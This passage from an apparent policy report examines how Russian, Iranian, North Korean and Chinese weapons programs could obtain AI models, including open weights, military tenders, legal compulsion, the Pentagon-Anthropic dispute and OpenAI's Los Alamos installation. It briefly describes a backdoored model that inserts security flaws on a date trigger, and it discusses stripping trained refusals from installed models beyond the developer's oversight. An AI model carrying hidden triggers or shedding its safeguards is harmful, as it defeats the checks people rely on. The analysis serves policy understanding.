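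GigaChat could still be in use at a weapons institute without Sber knowing. Sber executive Andrey Belevtsev said in November 2025 that any Russian company could install the models inside its own closed network and train them further on sensitive data (Газета.Ru's *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок* (2025)). He called this real technological sovereignty. Anyone abroad who downloads the weights can do the same.

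### Iran's platform and university models

Iran's government has put most of its AI effort into a national platform, a shared service on which state bodies can build assistants. In March 2025 it showed a prototype developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. At a November 2026 exhibition, officials presented the platform and seven assistants, including one for the president and others for tax and labour matters. Most of the government's assistants were still in testing, according to Tehran Times' *AI expo opens to showcase domestic capabilities, promote technology use in governance*. The first phase of the project makes laws and administrative rules searchable, a use far removed from laboratory work.

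Iranian universities and companies have mostly adapted foreign models. In 2024 a University of Tehran team built PersianMind from Meta's Llama 2 by adding 10,000 Persian word fragments to its vocabulary and training it on nearly 2 billion fragments of Persian text. The team reported results in Persian comparable to those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then about ten months old. The computing was tiny:

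- 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about three days on one H100 at 35% of its rated speed.

The Iranian software company Part made its Dorna model from Llama 3 in a similar way. Training a general-purpose foundation model from scratch is still mostly an ambition. In December 2025, officials unveiled a science ministry action plan that includes support for at least three foundation models trained on domestic data (Tehran Times' *AI education to expand from schools to universities*). By September 2026, parliament had passed a national AI law that creates a fund and specialised centres, according to the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed (2026).

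Iran has little publicly known computing power. In 2021 it unveiled Simorgh, a national supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology, with a speed of 0.56 petaflops in the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific simulation. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can in theory match that speed. The government may have bought much more computing power since then, and it would be unlikely to disclose smuggled chips.

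Iranian buyers have long obtained American chips despite sanctions. In 2007 a research centre at Amirkabir announced a computer with more than 200 AMD processors, and AMD said it had never authorised a sale. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons parts, found in 2022 that American companies had made most of the components it examined in Iranian drones. In December 2024 US prosecutors charged an employee of the chipmaker Analog Devices and an Iranian businessman with illegally supplying Iran with navigation technology for drones. These cases, which involve cheap or ordinary parts, show that Iran has working procurement networks, but not that the networks have delivered thousands of AI chips.

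War has done more visible damage. The US and Israeli attacks hit Iran's national AI platform, although the vice-presidency for science said its core and software had survived (Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*). The government planned to restore service using private companies' capacity, which suggests it had lost some of its own computers. In the June 2025 war, Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists, according to the Associated Press. Although they were not AI specialists, a weapons program needs experts like them to judge a model's answers, and more computing power cannot replace them.

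Iran's share of AI conference papers was falling before the wars. Tehran Times puts it at 1.9% until 2014 and 0.5% since 2022, and attributes the decline to sanctions, smaller research budgets and changes in science policy. Iran's share of open-source AI projects, however, rose from 0.3% in 2022 to 1.1% in 2023. This pattern is consistent with Iranian programmers being good at adapting software that others publish.

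The platform appeals to the state mainly because it works inside Iran. In January 2026 the government cut off almost all internet access during protests, and soon afterwards the vice-president for science said that a domestic platform must provide vital services even when communications are limited (Mehr News Agency, 2026). First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref later described the task as bringing AI into key government and defence industries, and officials approved a roadmap, according to Vestnik Kavkaza, a Russian news site that covers the region. No military user is named in these statements.

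### North Korea's chatbot and its hardware

North Korea presented its first official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at an IT exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. An AI institute at Kim Il Sung University developed it with Phurunhanul, a company that sells smartphones. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. Most of what outsiders know comes from a state television report that 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center in Washington, has analysed. The report shows software first sorting each question by type, and a warning not to ask about politics (New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*).

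A banner at the stand described the model as "our style", a phrase North Korea uses for things it has developed itself. 38 North thinks that the developers more likely built on a foreign open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and that the chatbot runs on a closed network. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* adds other possibilities, including a search tool over approved documents or a foreign model with special instructions. A television clip is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but the known hardware makes training from scratch unlikely.

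South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS) worked out what hardware North Korean researchers had from papers their institutions published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The papers cover face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video. 羅 (2026) reports in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* that they mention Nvidia's Tesla P100, the RTX 2070 gaming card and the Snapdragon 820 phone chip, all from 2016 to 2018. INSS suspects that North Korea got the hardware second-hand or through third countries, mainly China, with help from shippers and financial channels in Southeast Asia.

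A P100 holds 16 gigabytes and has about a fiftieth of an H100's speed. That gives a rough idea of what a North Korean laboratory could do with such chips:

- Two of them could hold Qwen 3.8-27B in the one-byte format.
- Holding DeepSeek V4 Pro would take 100.
- Training a model like YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch on 100 of them would take about 30 years.
- A PersianMind-sized adaptation would take one chip about four months.

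Drawing on North Korean publications, Choi Hyun-kyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information says that the country imports foreign open models and tunes them heavily for defence, industry, farming, medicine and teaching. In 2025 a Kim Il Sung University team published a paper on improving training efficiency after studying the structure of ChatGPT and Llama. Choi calls North Korea a "resource-constrained fast follower" that lacks the resources to build large models but is skilled at shrinking and modifying other people's (머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026)). He also says that some people behind North Korea's Go-playing program, which won international computer tournaments in the 1990s, now work in defence science.

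The hardware in the papers may not be the best that North Korea owns, because university researchers publish and weapons institutes mostly do not. The government could use the money its hackers steal to buy the two smuggled servers that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs.

### Overseas workers and foreign tools

Thousands of North Koreans work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, and many use foreign AI models to do it. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one worker who, during an interview with an AI company, copied the live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. About 20 other companies approached him that day about AI jobs.

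Most of these workers only earn money, but 38 North says some have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property and some seek out AI jobs. Those jobs give them training at a foreign company's expense and access to its code. Reports also describe a new unit of North Korea's military intelligence agency, Research Center 227, near the universities that produce the country's hackers and AI specialists. If these reports are right, North Korea has an organised way to bring home what its workers learn.

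KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia* reports that in July 2025 the head of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries. A 2016 UN resolution bans scientific cooperation with North Korea, and he admitted that sanctions made such cooperation difficult.

The best evidence of a North Korean state body running general models on its own machines concerns the hacking group Kimsuky. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, free programs for running open-weight models on an ordinary computer (Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026)). The group also had software that lets a model search a collection of documents and answer questions from them, which is useful for sorting through stolen files. A weapons institute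 could use the same free software on its own records.

### How little outsiders can see

North Korea publishes very little AI research internationally. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched a database of journal and conference papers for about 800 AI terms and found 161 North Korean publications between 2017 and 2023, compared with about 860,000 from China. North Korea ranked 145th of 160 countries. Chinese institutions took part in roughly 70 of the 161 papers.

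The count includes papers that are not really about AI, because some of the search terms are ordinary statistics. It also omits North Korea's domestic journals, where much of the work appears. A 2022 study in one such journal covered training software to make decisions in a war game. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the software earned rewards for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy and for surviving longer. The study also cited work by a Chinese researcher from a military institution.

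Military claims are even harder to check. North Korean state media announced a test of an AI-equipped torpedo, Zam-2.0, in October 2026 but released no images (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo*). Kim Jong Un has said that a new rocket launcher uses AI, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). It is unclear what the AI does in either weapon. Also in October, South Korea's spy agency told lawmakers that the North had created a body to lead defence AI (송, 2026, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*). That is plausible, but a new office is little evidence of technical ability.

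Kim, a professor at Seoul National University, argues in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* that the North lacks the chips, data and electricity to build advanced models but can still do damage by fitting limited AI into weapons it already has. He is writing about drones, missiles and hacking, where a small model on a cheap chip can be enough. His argument applies less easily to biological or chemical research, where general models help most with long and difficult tasks.

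### Published AI research on reactors and explosives

Scientists at several institutions linked to weapons work, or under broad sanctions, have published or announced AI research in nuclear engineering, physics and chemistry. The examples show only that the research exists, and all have ordinary civilian or safety uses.

| Country | Institution | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Kim Il Sung University | Arranging fuel in a nuclear power reactor |
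| Iran | Malek Ashtar University of Technology | Predicting how sensitive explosives are to impact |
| Russia | National Centre for Physics and Mathematics, Sarov | AI and big data in technical, industrial, natural and social systems |

The North Korean paper applied a genetic algorithm, which improves a solution by repeatedly combining and altering the best attempts so far, to a 1,000-megawatt power reactor. The website 38 North classes this as a civilian application. Chemists at the Iranian university published their study, which used a small neural network, in 2006. The university belongs to the defence ministry, and the UN Security Council sanctioned it in 2010. The Russian centre is in Sarov, a closed city. VNIIEF, Russia's oldest nuclear weapons laboratory, is also there and helped to found the centre.

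The North Korean and Iranian studies used small specialised programs that can run on an ordinary computer. They would not have needed a general model, whether home-built or downloaded.

### What a home-built model adds

| Possible advantage over a downloaded model | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| National language | Small | Small, and adapting a foreign model gives most of it | Small |
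| Use with classified data | None | None | None |
| Official trust | Real | Limited while the weights are foreign | Limited while the weights are foreign |
| Independence from foreign developers | Real, about a year behind the frontier | Little | Little |

A model trained mostly on Russian text may understand Russian documents better, but Sber reports that GigaChat 4 scores only four points higher in conversation than an older Qwen model. Chemists and biologists also read most of their literature in English. North Korea's Korean differs from the South's, and its scientists presumably write reports in it, but tuning a downloaded model on those reports would make up for much of the difference.

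An institute can tune DeepSeek on secret documents as easily as GigaChat, so a model built at home offers no advantage for work with classified data, although developers often present such data as the main reason for a national model.

Trust is a better reason for Russia to train its own models. A developer could hide behaviour in the weights it releases, and tests may not find it. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour. An engineer at a Russian weapons institute might reasonably worry about this in Chinese software, but less in Sber's models, because Sber's staff work under Russian law. Iran and North Korea get much less of this benefit from their domestic models, because a model built on Llama or Qwen could keep any behaviour its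 original developer hid in it.

Training models domestically is most useful if foreign models become unavailable. If China adopts its draft export catalogue and refuses export licences for the largest models, a Russian institute would still get new versions of GigaChat. Sber publishes the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, so for now Iranian and North Korean institutes would get them too.

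## How governments get access to their own AI developers

Sber lets anyone download GigaChat, but a government may want things that its own AI developers do not publish, such as a closed model, an engineer's time or other users' records. The government can buy these, use its shares and personal contacts in the company, work with company researchers in a shared institute, or order the company to cooperate.

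| Channel | What the government can get | Who has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A model on its own machines, with support | A contractor, who need not work for the developer |
| Ownership and personnel | Influence over decisions, early news of new models | A few directors, investors or staff |
| Shared research institutes | Joint projects and trained people | The researchers involved |
| Legal compulsion | In principle anything the company has, including closed weights | The managers who receive the order and the engineers who carry it out |

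Armed forces buy AI models fairly openly, so most of the public evidence is about purchases. A secret weapons program could use the same suppliers without issuing a public tender.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies, universities and laboratories to serve the armed forces as well as the economy, and of passing military technology to civilian industry in return. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy around 2015 and has chaired the commission that runs it since 2017. Officials now seldom use the phrase in public. Under the policy, private firms can get licences for military work, the armed forces post many of their orders online, and defence researchers share laboratories with universities and companies.

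*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined who wins the Chinese military's AI contracts. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than any other group. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. Some universities with no well-documented defence links also won contracts.

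Cheung and Lau (2025) found in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that private companies also win most of the contracts to build DeepSeek's models into military software. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province that may work on classified projects and builds its servers mainly around Huawei chips. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a contractor like 100 Trust can download a model, install it for the army and maintain it without telling DeepSeek who the customer is.

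These contracts show that a Chinese military institute can get a working model from an ordinary supplier. None of them shows that Beijing forces anyone to sell. The Pentagon buys from private companies too, and a young firm that wants a large customer doesn't need a government order to sell to the military.

### Shares, contacts and shared institutes

State money is common in Chinese AI companies, but it is often hard to say how much control it gives the state. WireScreen (2026), a company that sells corporate data, used registrations and stock exchange filings to trace the owners of five Chinese AI start-ups, and found a different mix of founders, technology companies and state investors in each. For example, if a city government owns 40% of an investment fund that owns 10% of a start-up, the city's indirect share is only 4%, but the fund may have a seat on the board and the city may also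 be subsidising the start-up's computing.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House committee on China, says that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. This dependence gives them good reason to agree to officials' requests. State bodies have also taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, although the known cases concern media and online content.

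Officials can also invite companies to a meeting. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Chinese officials met Alibaba and ByteDance in the summer of 2026 to discuss restricting access to the companies' models.

Evidence about personal contacts is weaker. The risk analysis firm Exiger found that some of DeepSeek's researchers had earlier ties to military-affiliated laboratories and defence universities, according to FDD (2025). Universities with defence work train many of China's engineers, so some overlap is likely at any large Chinese AI company. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the House investigation also reported that people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai's models, several times, most recently in August. The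 committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Shared institutes leave less trace than contracts because they mainly transfer knowledge. Zhipu grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that monitors social media, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. A biological weapons program could similarly invite a model engineer to spend a year at a civilian institute that also does weapons work. The engineer would bring useful skills and might never learn about that work.

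### What the Chinese military wants models for

The first well-known case involved an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, the army's main research body. They had built a chatbot called ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues, so that it could answer questions and process intelligence. They claimed that it beat models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they measured this. The computing would have been trivial. If each dialogue had 1,000 text fragments:

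- 6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six hours on one H100 chip at 35% of its rated speed.

Chinese models had become good enough by 2025 for military buyers to ask for them by name. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 paper by CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from three years. Five of the examples in the table come from that paper. The other two, the GLM office network and the command system, come from the House investigation, as reported by IANS.

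| Date | Model | Use the military named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training range with "intelligent attack" |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and images |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Command system |
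| No date given | DeepSeek | Controlling groups of unmanned vehicles |
| No date given | DeepSeek | Propaganda and "psychological attack" |

The House investigation also cites a July 10 notice for a cyber range. The notice has the same wording as the one from March 2025, so the two may concern the same project.

The Chinese military laboratory behind the May 2025 request wanted 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, to use with "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. Two H100s can hold both models, which together need only about 102 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the laboratory probably planned some training as well. DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model of that period was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from R1, so the laboratory was probably using a model derived from American weights.

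Tenders show what military units asked for, which they may never have received or used. These requests are also a tiny part of military buying. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in that time. Reuters saw a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders in Cheung and Lau's study (Taipei Times, 2025).

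Chinese military experts disagree about how useful these models are. A senior fighter-jet designer in Shenyang said in 2025 that his team used DeepSeek, and he praised its potential for aeronautical research. Evaluators at defence research institutes complained of inconsistent response times, results they could not reproduce, and tests too small to be informative. Researchers at an artillery academy reportedly judged DeepSeek's R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommended V3 as more compact, but the two models have the same number of weights. Either the researchers made a basic mistake or someone misreported their argument, and either is a reason to treat the papers' other technical claims with care.

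These studies describe no uses in biology or chemistry. That is weak evidence that no such uses exist, partly because an army would not advertise for a weapons program on a public website, and partly because the studies mostly cover other subjects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), for example, covers command, communications, intelligence and targeting, so a laboratory's order for a model would have been outside its scope. The best public evidence of military-linked biologists using AI is still Anthropic's account of the virologists, who used Claude.

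Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare in Beijing, wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified information. According to NDTV, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Building it apparently meant sharing some sensitive code with an American company.

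### What the 1260H list does and does not prove

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. Section 1260H of the defence policy act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to keep the list. A company can qualify if the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to the defence industry. A research partnership with China's industry ministry, premises in a military-civil fusion zone or a licence for military production may be enough to make a company a contributor.

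Judges have found the Pentagon's evidence uneven. In 2021 one blocked the listing of the phone maker Xiaomi under an older version of the law. The evidence included an award that Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese state. In 2025 another judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI but rejected several of the Pentagon's grounds, including its claim about Communist Party ownership.

A listing is therefore reasonable evidence that a company has some tie to China's defence industry, but the tie can be slight. It does not show that the company sells AI to the army, much less that Alibaba has given anyone its closed weights. It is also not evidence of biological or chemical work, which the legal test does not cover. A company that is not listed may still supply the army, because the law does not cover suppliers with no business in the United States.

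### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Western officials who worry about Chinese technology often cite Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017. It requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. People who obstruct the agencies face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the offence is serious.

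On the broad reading, these articles oblige any Chinese company to hand over whatever an intelligence agency asks for and to keep quiet about it. Anthropic relied on a similar view of Chinese law when it barred Chinese-owned customers. On the narrow reading, "in accordance with the law" means an agency needs another legal basis for each demand. Another article also requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of organisations. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not let the government force the company to build secret access into its equipment.

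Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argues that the wording of Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law matters little because no court will take a company's side against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs a project that translates Chinese laws, thinks foreigners overstate what Article 7 says, but agrees that the text doesn't settle what the state can do in practice. The central question is whether a company can refuse. No public case shows a company winning such a dispute or an agency using Article 7 to take a model's weights.

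Even on the broad reading, Article 7 fits weapons work poorly because it concerns intelligence, and a laboratory developing a pathogen is not gathering intelligence. Article 77 of the 2015 National Security Law fits better because it obliges organisations and citizens to give necessary support to the relevant military bodies as well as the security services. A ministry that wanted a model for a weapons institute would probably not cite either law. An official could just ask, and a company that depends on state funds, subsidised chips and government licences would find it hard to refuse.

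### Russia's powers

Under Russia's 1995 law on the Federal Security Service (FSB), organisations must help the service carry out its duties, and communications companies must install the equipment it asks for. The FSB can also place its own officers inside companies, formally with the consent of the company's head. Amendments from 2016 require telecoms companies to store the content of their customers' messages for up to six months.

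The Russian law most directly relevant to AI model developers dates from July 2022, a few months into the full invasion of Ukraine. It lets the government introduce "special economic measures" that bar companies from refusing state contracts that support military operations abroad. A domestic research program might not count as such support, but few Russian executives would want to argue that in court.

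The government hardly needs these powers over Sber because it owns half of the bank plus one share. It has no such stake in Yandex, which a group of Russian investors bought in 2024, but Yandex is subject to the same laws.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has fought publicly with one of its own developers, Anthropic, over access to its models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two then negotiated over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). During the talks, officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that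 lets the President make companies put government orders first.

In the end, the government excluded Anthropic instead of compelling it to cooperate. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the Pentagon bar a company's products from Pentagon contracts, including from contractors' work on them. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

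| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public statements | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion remains available to the Pentagon |

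Two incidents helped persuade the appeals court. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation under its terms of use (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic later resolved the refusals (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its government model after installation. The majority still thought that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the military, even if the company had no access to the installed copy (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

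The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

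Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a dispute that went beyond the two limits discussed in the negotiations. He said Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The same account cites a CNBC report that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

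This dispute, like the June order that briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, shows that the US government can seriously harm a company. But the exclusion did not get the Pentagon a version of Claude on its preferred terms. It also turned an argument over contract language into two lawsuits and months of news coverage, publicity that a government hiding a weapons program could not tolerate. A government with several developers can more easily go to a willing one than force an unwilling one. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon when the talks with Anthropic broke down.

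### Commercial models in American nuclear weapons laboratories

A developer can agree to install its model on a weapons laboratory's own machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there would share it with the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI said the model would support work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. It also said that it would review uses selectively and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

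Venado has about 2,560 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is more than three times the amount defined as "significant" in the November export rule. Much of that capacity is used for simulations rather than chatbots.

Running a closed model this way takes several steps:

1. The developer copies the weights onto storage that staff can carry into the laboratory, since the network has no connection to the internet.
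2. Laboratory engineers load them and check that the model behaves like the developer's own copy. The developer may send cleared staff to help.
3. Scientists log in with their clearances. Their questions, files and the model's answers stay on the laboratory's machines, out of the developer's sight.
4. The laboratory repeats the delivery whenever it wants a newer model.

If the laboratory trains the model further on secret documents, their contents may be recoverable from the weights. The laboratory would then have to treat the whole model as secret, and a scientist cleared for one project might extract facts about another. It can avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged and using separate software to fetch only the documents that each user may read. A foreign weapons institute that runs a model on its own records would face the same choice.

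The developer gives up almost all of its oversight under such an arrangement. It can negotiate the uses beforehand and decide whether to deliver the next version, but it cannot monitor individual questions. Trained refusals are the only safeguard delivered with the weights, which is why Claude's refusals mattered to the appeals court. Developers can make a government version that refuses less, as Anthropic did.

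OpenAI could announce its agreement because the United States openly has nuclear weapons. It could also judge the customer, the purpose and the public reaction. A government that denies having a biological weapons program cannot give its developers the same chance to announce or judge an agreement without revealing the program to them.

### What compulsion would add

If a government ordered a developer to give its best closed model to a secret biological institute, along with engineers to run it and remove its refusals, the institute could get everything that Los Alamos got and more. The developer would have no say over how the model was used. The order could also cover a model that the company is still testing, months before its public release.

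But the order adds people who know about the institute. If 30 company employees learn enough to expose it, and each has a one in a hundred chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

- 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% in one year.
- 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78% over five years.

If each employee had a 1% chance of defecting each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one defection within five years would be about 78% with 30 employees and 14% with three. The 1% is an invented figure. Even a single defector can do great damage. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and told its government that the Soviet Union still had a large biological weapons program. AI engineers may be a greater risk than a weapons institute's own staff, because many have worked or studied abroad, can easily find jobs there, and never chose to work on weapons.

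A government can reduce this risk by lying about the purpose. It could tell the developer that a vaccine institute needs a model on a closed network because its patient data is private. Companies often get such requests, so the engineers would have little reason to suspect anything. But if the cover story is good enough, the institute can buy the same installation as an ordinary customer, without a legal order that someone might ask about.

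The institute does not need the developer's cooperation to use most Chinese models, because most Chinese labs publish their weights (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). Its exposure is then limited to its own staff, any contractors and its chip orders.

Compulsion is also a poor way to get good work from engineers. A model's weights work the same whoever holds them, but unwilling engineers can work slowly, withhold what they know about the model's faults or resign. Money, prestige and appeals to patriotism would probably work better, and the Chinese and Russian governments can use all three.

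Orders would become more useful if developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba has already kept its large Qwen 4 closed, and China's draft export catalogue could make others do the same. A Chinese program would then have to choose between the latest downloadable model and a closed one that might be a few months ahead but would require involving the company. An institute that wants help with translation, software and literature would rarely tell 30 more people about its work to get that advantage, but it might tell three of them if it were stuck on a problem that only the better model could solve.
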